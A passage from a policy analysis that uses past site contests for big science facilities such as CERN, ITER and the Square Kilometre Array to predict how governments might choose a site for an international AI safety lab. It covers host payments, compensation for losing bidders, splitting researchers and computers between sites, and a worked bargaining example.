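| European synchrotron, 1984 | Grenoble and seven others | No ranking | About 2 years | About 68% from France and Germany together | Wind tunnel for Germany | No |
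| ITER, 2005 | Cadarache, Rokkasho | Both suitable | 18 months | 50%, later 45.5% | Orders and projects worth about €796 million, plus posts | Some research centres in Japan |
| European Spallation Source, 2009 | Lund, Bilbao, Debrecen | All suitable | 27 months | Sweden 35%, Denmark 12.5% | Work for Spain, agreed after the vote | Data centre in Copenhagen |
| Square Kilometre Array, 2012 | Southern Africa, Australia with New Zealand | Both suitable, southern Africa preferred | 69 months | 55% from three hosts | Part of the telescope | Yes |
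| Its headquarters, 2015 | Jodrell Bank, Padua | Both suitable, Padua better on most criteria | 6 months | 14% assumed by the panel | None reported | No |

Seven cases is a small sample, and most of the candidates were European. All seven projects went ahead, so the table leaves out failures such as the International Linear Collider. Hallonsten compared four European laboratories and thought that adding three more would not reveal a clear trend, because the laboratories differed in purpose, politics and technology. ESFRI drew lessons from past contests but warned against general guidelines. The confidence levels here are therefore judgements, and they assume that several governments have seriously decided to fund a lab.

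### Experts will approve several sites, and governments will choose

In six assessments between 1952 and 2015, assessors approved every site still in contention. Two of the assessments were for ITER, and the others were for CERN, the European Spallation Source, the Square Kilometre Array (SKA) and the SKA's headquarters. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates a probability from a short record by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, gives a 7 in 8 (88%) chance that assessors would approve every remaining site next time. The evidence is a little weaker than this suggests, because the two ITER assessments covered some of the same sites.

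The main counterexample is the SKA's 2006 shortlist, when scientists eliminated two of the four candidates because of natural features of their sites. An AI lab has few requirements of that kind, though security may be one. Experts also twice preferred a site for the SKA, but the members chose something else. Confidence in this prediction is about 85%.

### The host will pay well above an ordinary share

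ITER's host agreed to pay five times as much as any other member. Germany took 53.6% of the shares in the XFEL, and Russia was the only other country to take more than 4%, according to Hallonsten.

But Switzerland paid less than 4% of the cost of CERN, and the panel for the SKA's headquarters expected the host to pay 14% instead of 12%. An office brings its host fewer contracts than a reactor does, so other members have less reason to demand a large premium. The premium for an AI safety lab would therefore depend on what the host received. A country that housed only the researchers might offer little more than a building, while one that housed the computers could have to pay billions.

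It is about 70% likely that the main host would pay at least twice an ordinary share. Much of the extra would probably be buildings, electricity and computing time.

### The strongest loser will want compensation agreed in advance

Japan accepted a rival site for ITER, Germany for the synchrotron and Australia for the SKA, each only after securing compensation. ESFRI thought Japan received so much compensation that it did not see itself as a loser.

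Spain is the counterexample, since it accepted Lund as the site of the European Spallation Source without compensation agreed in advance. But Spain could not block that project, whereas Japan could have delayed ITER or spent its money elsewhere.

The prediction therefore holds mainly for losers that can do serious damage by leaving. It has about a 75% chance of holding if the members decide by consensus, but about a 50% chance if they vote by majority. Small countries would have less bargaining power under either rule. ESFRI suggested studying whether these countries' payments to several large projects could count together towards compensation, and encouraged them to set up specialised partner institutes.

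### Separable parts will be shared out

The SKA, the European weather centre and the European Spallation Source all have permanent parts in more than one country.

According to ESFRI, the planners of the Integrated Carbon Observing System, which measures greenhouse gases across Europe, intended such a division from the start. They wanted four central facilities and a coordination office because the expertise was already spread out. By May 2009 the likely hosts were Finland for the office, Germany for the analytical laboratory, Italy for ecosystems, France for the atmosphere, and Britain or Norway for the oceans. ESFRI found that governments rarely fight over the individual sites of such networks, because each site costs fairly little.

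Governments do not divide everything they could. They kept the SKA's headquarters in one place, and CERN put its second laboratory beside the first. But an AI lab is unusually easy to divide, so there is about an 85% chance that at least two countries would house a permanent part of it.

### A vote on a site will not secure the money

After the vote for Lund, Sweden needed five more years to gather enough pledges to start building, and the second phase of the SKA has a site but still no construction budget. Countries can also reduce their contributions after signing an agreement. Hallonsten notes that Britain and Italy did this with the synchrotron, which cut its budget by 6%.

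ITER is a partial exception because its members negotiated the site and the main contributions together. Britain also doubled its pledge to the SKA before the vote on the headquarters. In both cases, bargaining before the decision produced the money. If governments voted on a site for an AI lab without making binding pledges, there is about a 90% chance that the lab would still be short of money a year later.

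### Researchers can leave

A safety researcher can work for a private company, whereas a physicist who needs the world's largest collider has to use CERN's. In 2025 companies produced 87 of the 95 most notable AI models and universities produced one, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A public lab would therefore have to hire many of its staff from companies or compete with companies for them.

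Stanford HAI found that the United States has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, while Switzerland and Singapore have the most per person. The number moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and it fell by 80% in the latest year alone.

Researchers already in the United States tend to stay. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, traced 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, and ten had left for Chinese companies or universities. The sample came from one conference and may not be representative, but it suggests that a lab elsewhere would struggle to attract established researchers from the United States. It might do better with people who would once have moved to the United States but no longer do.

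In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki suggest recruiting a few prominent scientists first, because others will want to work with them. Britain's and America's AI safety institutes did this with Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano. In a site contest, rules on pay and visas may therefore matter more than the building. Assessors could also ask senior researchers which sites they would move to. Doing so for ITER might have warned Japan that it would not fill its share of the posts.

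### The computers can be elsewhere

Computing power is even more concentrated than talent. The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection from the American research group Epoch AI. Five American companies held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also found that the private sector's share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

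The countries that usually compete for big laboratories have little AI computing power. Epoch AI described the shares of Germany, Japan and France in May 2025 as marginal. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together had less computing power than one Amazon and Anthropic site in Indiana. A large European gigafactory is required to have 100,000 processors, about 0.6% of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI counted worldwide, with both figures in H100 equivalents.

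The lab's researchers need not work near its computing cluster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a cluster's location does not determine who uses it, because many customers connect remotely. A lab in Geneva or Singapore could rent processors in another country, but it would then depend on that country's laws and on a company that might also own the models the lab was testing.

### Security and access to models

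A safety lab would probably need to study models that companies have not released. Published information is often not enough, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code or size of several of their largest models. Researchers can test a model's answers remotely, but they usually need a copy of the model, or permission to work on the company's systems, to examine its inner workings.

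Companies would have to trust the site before sending a copy of a model, and their governments might forbid the transfer. A bidder could build a secure building but could not promise access to the models by itself, so lack of access might eliminate candidates as the ionosphere did for the SKA. Carnegie Endowment reports that Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract data centres. A site there might win easily on cost and still fail if American companies would not send it their unreleased models. This would give the United States strong influence over the choice of site even if it did not bid.

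Reddel and Pataki propose several levels of security, with open research at one level and sensitive work at another. A lab could then keep most of its researchers in an open building and do the sensitive work at a smaller site that the companies accept. The researchers would have to travel to that site or connect to it through tightly controlled systems.

### Past contests were slow compared with AI

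The median contest in the table took about two years, and AI can change a great deal in that time. The hardest tier of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark consists mostly of research-level mathematics problems written by professors and postdoctoral researchers. The best score on it was about 5% in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology site QbitAI (量子位).

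Epoch AI revised the test in between, correcting 12 of the original 50 problems and removing seven. Faulty problems may have lowered the early scores, but they cannot explain a score of 5%, because 31 problems needed no change. The same model solved only two of 68 problems in a newer set based on open questions, so the result does not mean that AI can solve every problem in mathematics.

Equipment changes quickly too. New AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, new capacity would grow about sixfold during a two-year contest (2^(24/9)) and about 200-fold during a 69-month contest like the SKA's (2^(69/9)). A bid that promised a fixed number of processors could be badly out of date before the lab opened.

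Governments could instead ask bidders for a yearly computing budget and let the lab decide what to buy. They could also hire staff at a temporary site before choosing the permanent one. But rival bidders might object, because a temporary site can gain an advantage, as Culham did by housing JET's design team.

### Three ways to choose a site

An open contest would probably raise the most money. Competition raised Britain's pledge to the SKA and revived the European Spallation Source. ESFRI also argues that competition improves the final project if the candidates share an understanding of the technical options. A contest need not take years. The weather centre chose Bonn ten weeks after Germany submitted its bid, but it already had members, a budget and a voting rule, all of which a new lab would have to agree on first.

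If speed matters most, a founding state could offer a site and invite others to join. China did this with its AI cooperation organisation in about a year. A founder could start hiring immediately and would have no losing bidder to compensate. Partners could contribute in kind, as they did in the 1980s at DESY, an accelerator laboratory in Hamburg. Hallonsten explains that DESY's next accelerator was too expensive for West Germany alone, so other countries supplied equipment and their scientists received partial access. Partners in an AI lab could contribute researchers or computing time instead.

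Partners may contribute very little, as most did at the XFEL. A safety lab would also need other governments to believe its findings, and they may not if one state controls its budget and staff.

The third option is to divide the lab among several sites from the start, so that more than one bidder could win. The members could then plan the division more carefully than the SKA's members did. Remote access makes it easy to keep the computers and the researchers at different sites. Splitting up the researchers would do more harm, and the weather centre moved some core staff to Bonn to avoid this. Each additional site also needs its own managers and security.

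The evidence best supports dividing the lab between only two sites, one for the researchers and one for the computers. Governments could agree on this split first and then hold a short contest for each site. The case for a founding state hosting the lab is stronger if the other governments are unlikely to agree on anything within a year or two.

### A hypothetical package for three bidders

Suppose states A, B and C all want to host the lab. The table shows invented values, in millions of euros over ten years, for hosting each part of it or supplying the director. These values are on top of the benefits of ordinary membership and exclude what the host pays to house that part.

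| Part | Value to A | Value to B | Value to C | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 600 | 400 | 300 | A |
| Computers | 250 | 400 | 200 | B |
| Secretariat | 60 | 80 | 120 | C |
| Director | 70 | 60 | 80 | C |

Each part goes to the state that values it most, for a total value of 1,200. Running three sites instead of one costs an extra 90, which leaves 1,110. If A hosted everything and supplied the director, the total would be 980 (600 + 250 + 60 + 70). Splitting the parts is worth 130 more than giving them all to A, but a single site would be better if the extra cost rose above 220.

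If the three share the extra cost equally, A has 570, B has 370 and C has 170. An equal split would give each 370, so A pays C 200 and B neither pays nor receives.

This package could fail in several ways. One is that A and B might drop C, much as France and Germany settled the synchrotron between themselves. A could then take the director and B the secretariat, for a total of 1,150. After paying the extra 60 for two sites, they would have 1,090 between them, compared with 740 in the package. But they would also have to replace C's ordinary contribution to the lab, so they would lose by dropping C only if that contribution were more than 350. If it were 300, they would gain 50.

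A might also prefer to build its own lab. If a national lab were worth 480 to A, A would reject the equal split, which leaves it with 370. A would pay C at most 90 (570 − 480), and C would end up with 260 unless B also paid.

Security could cause a larger problem. If the leading companies refused to let their models run on computers in B, the computers would have to go to A, where they are worth 250, and B would host nothing. With two sites, the total would fall to 990, or 330 each. A would then need to pay B 350 and C 150, raising its payments from 200 to 500. B's government would have to explain why it had accepted cash instead of a facility.

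C's share is also less secure than it looks, because the value of 80 for the director's post assumes that C keeps it for all ten years. If C lost the post after five years, it would lose about 40. C could ask for extra votes on the lab's council instead of the post.
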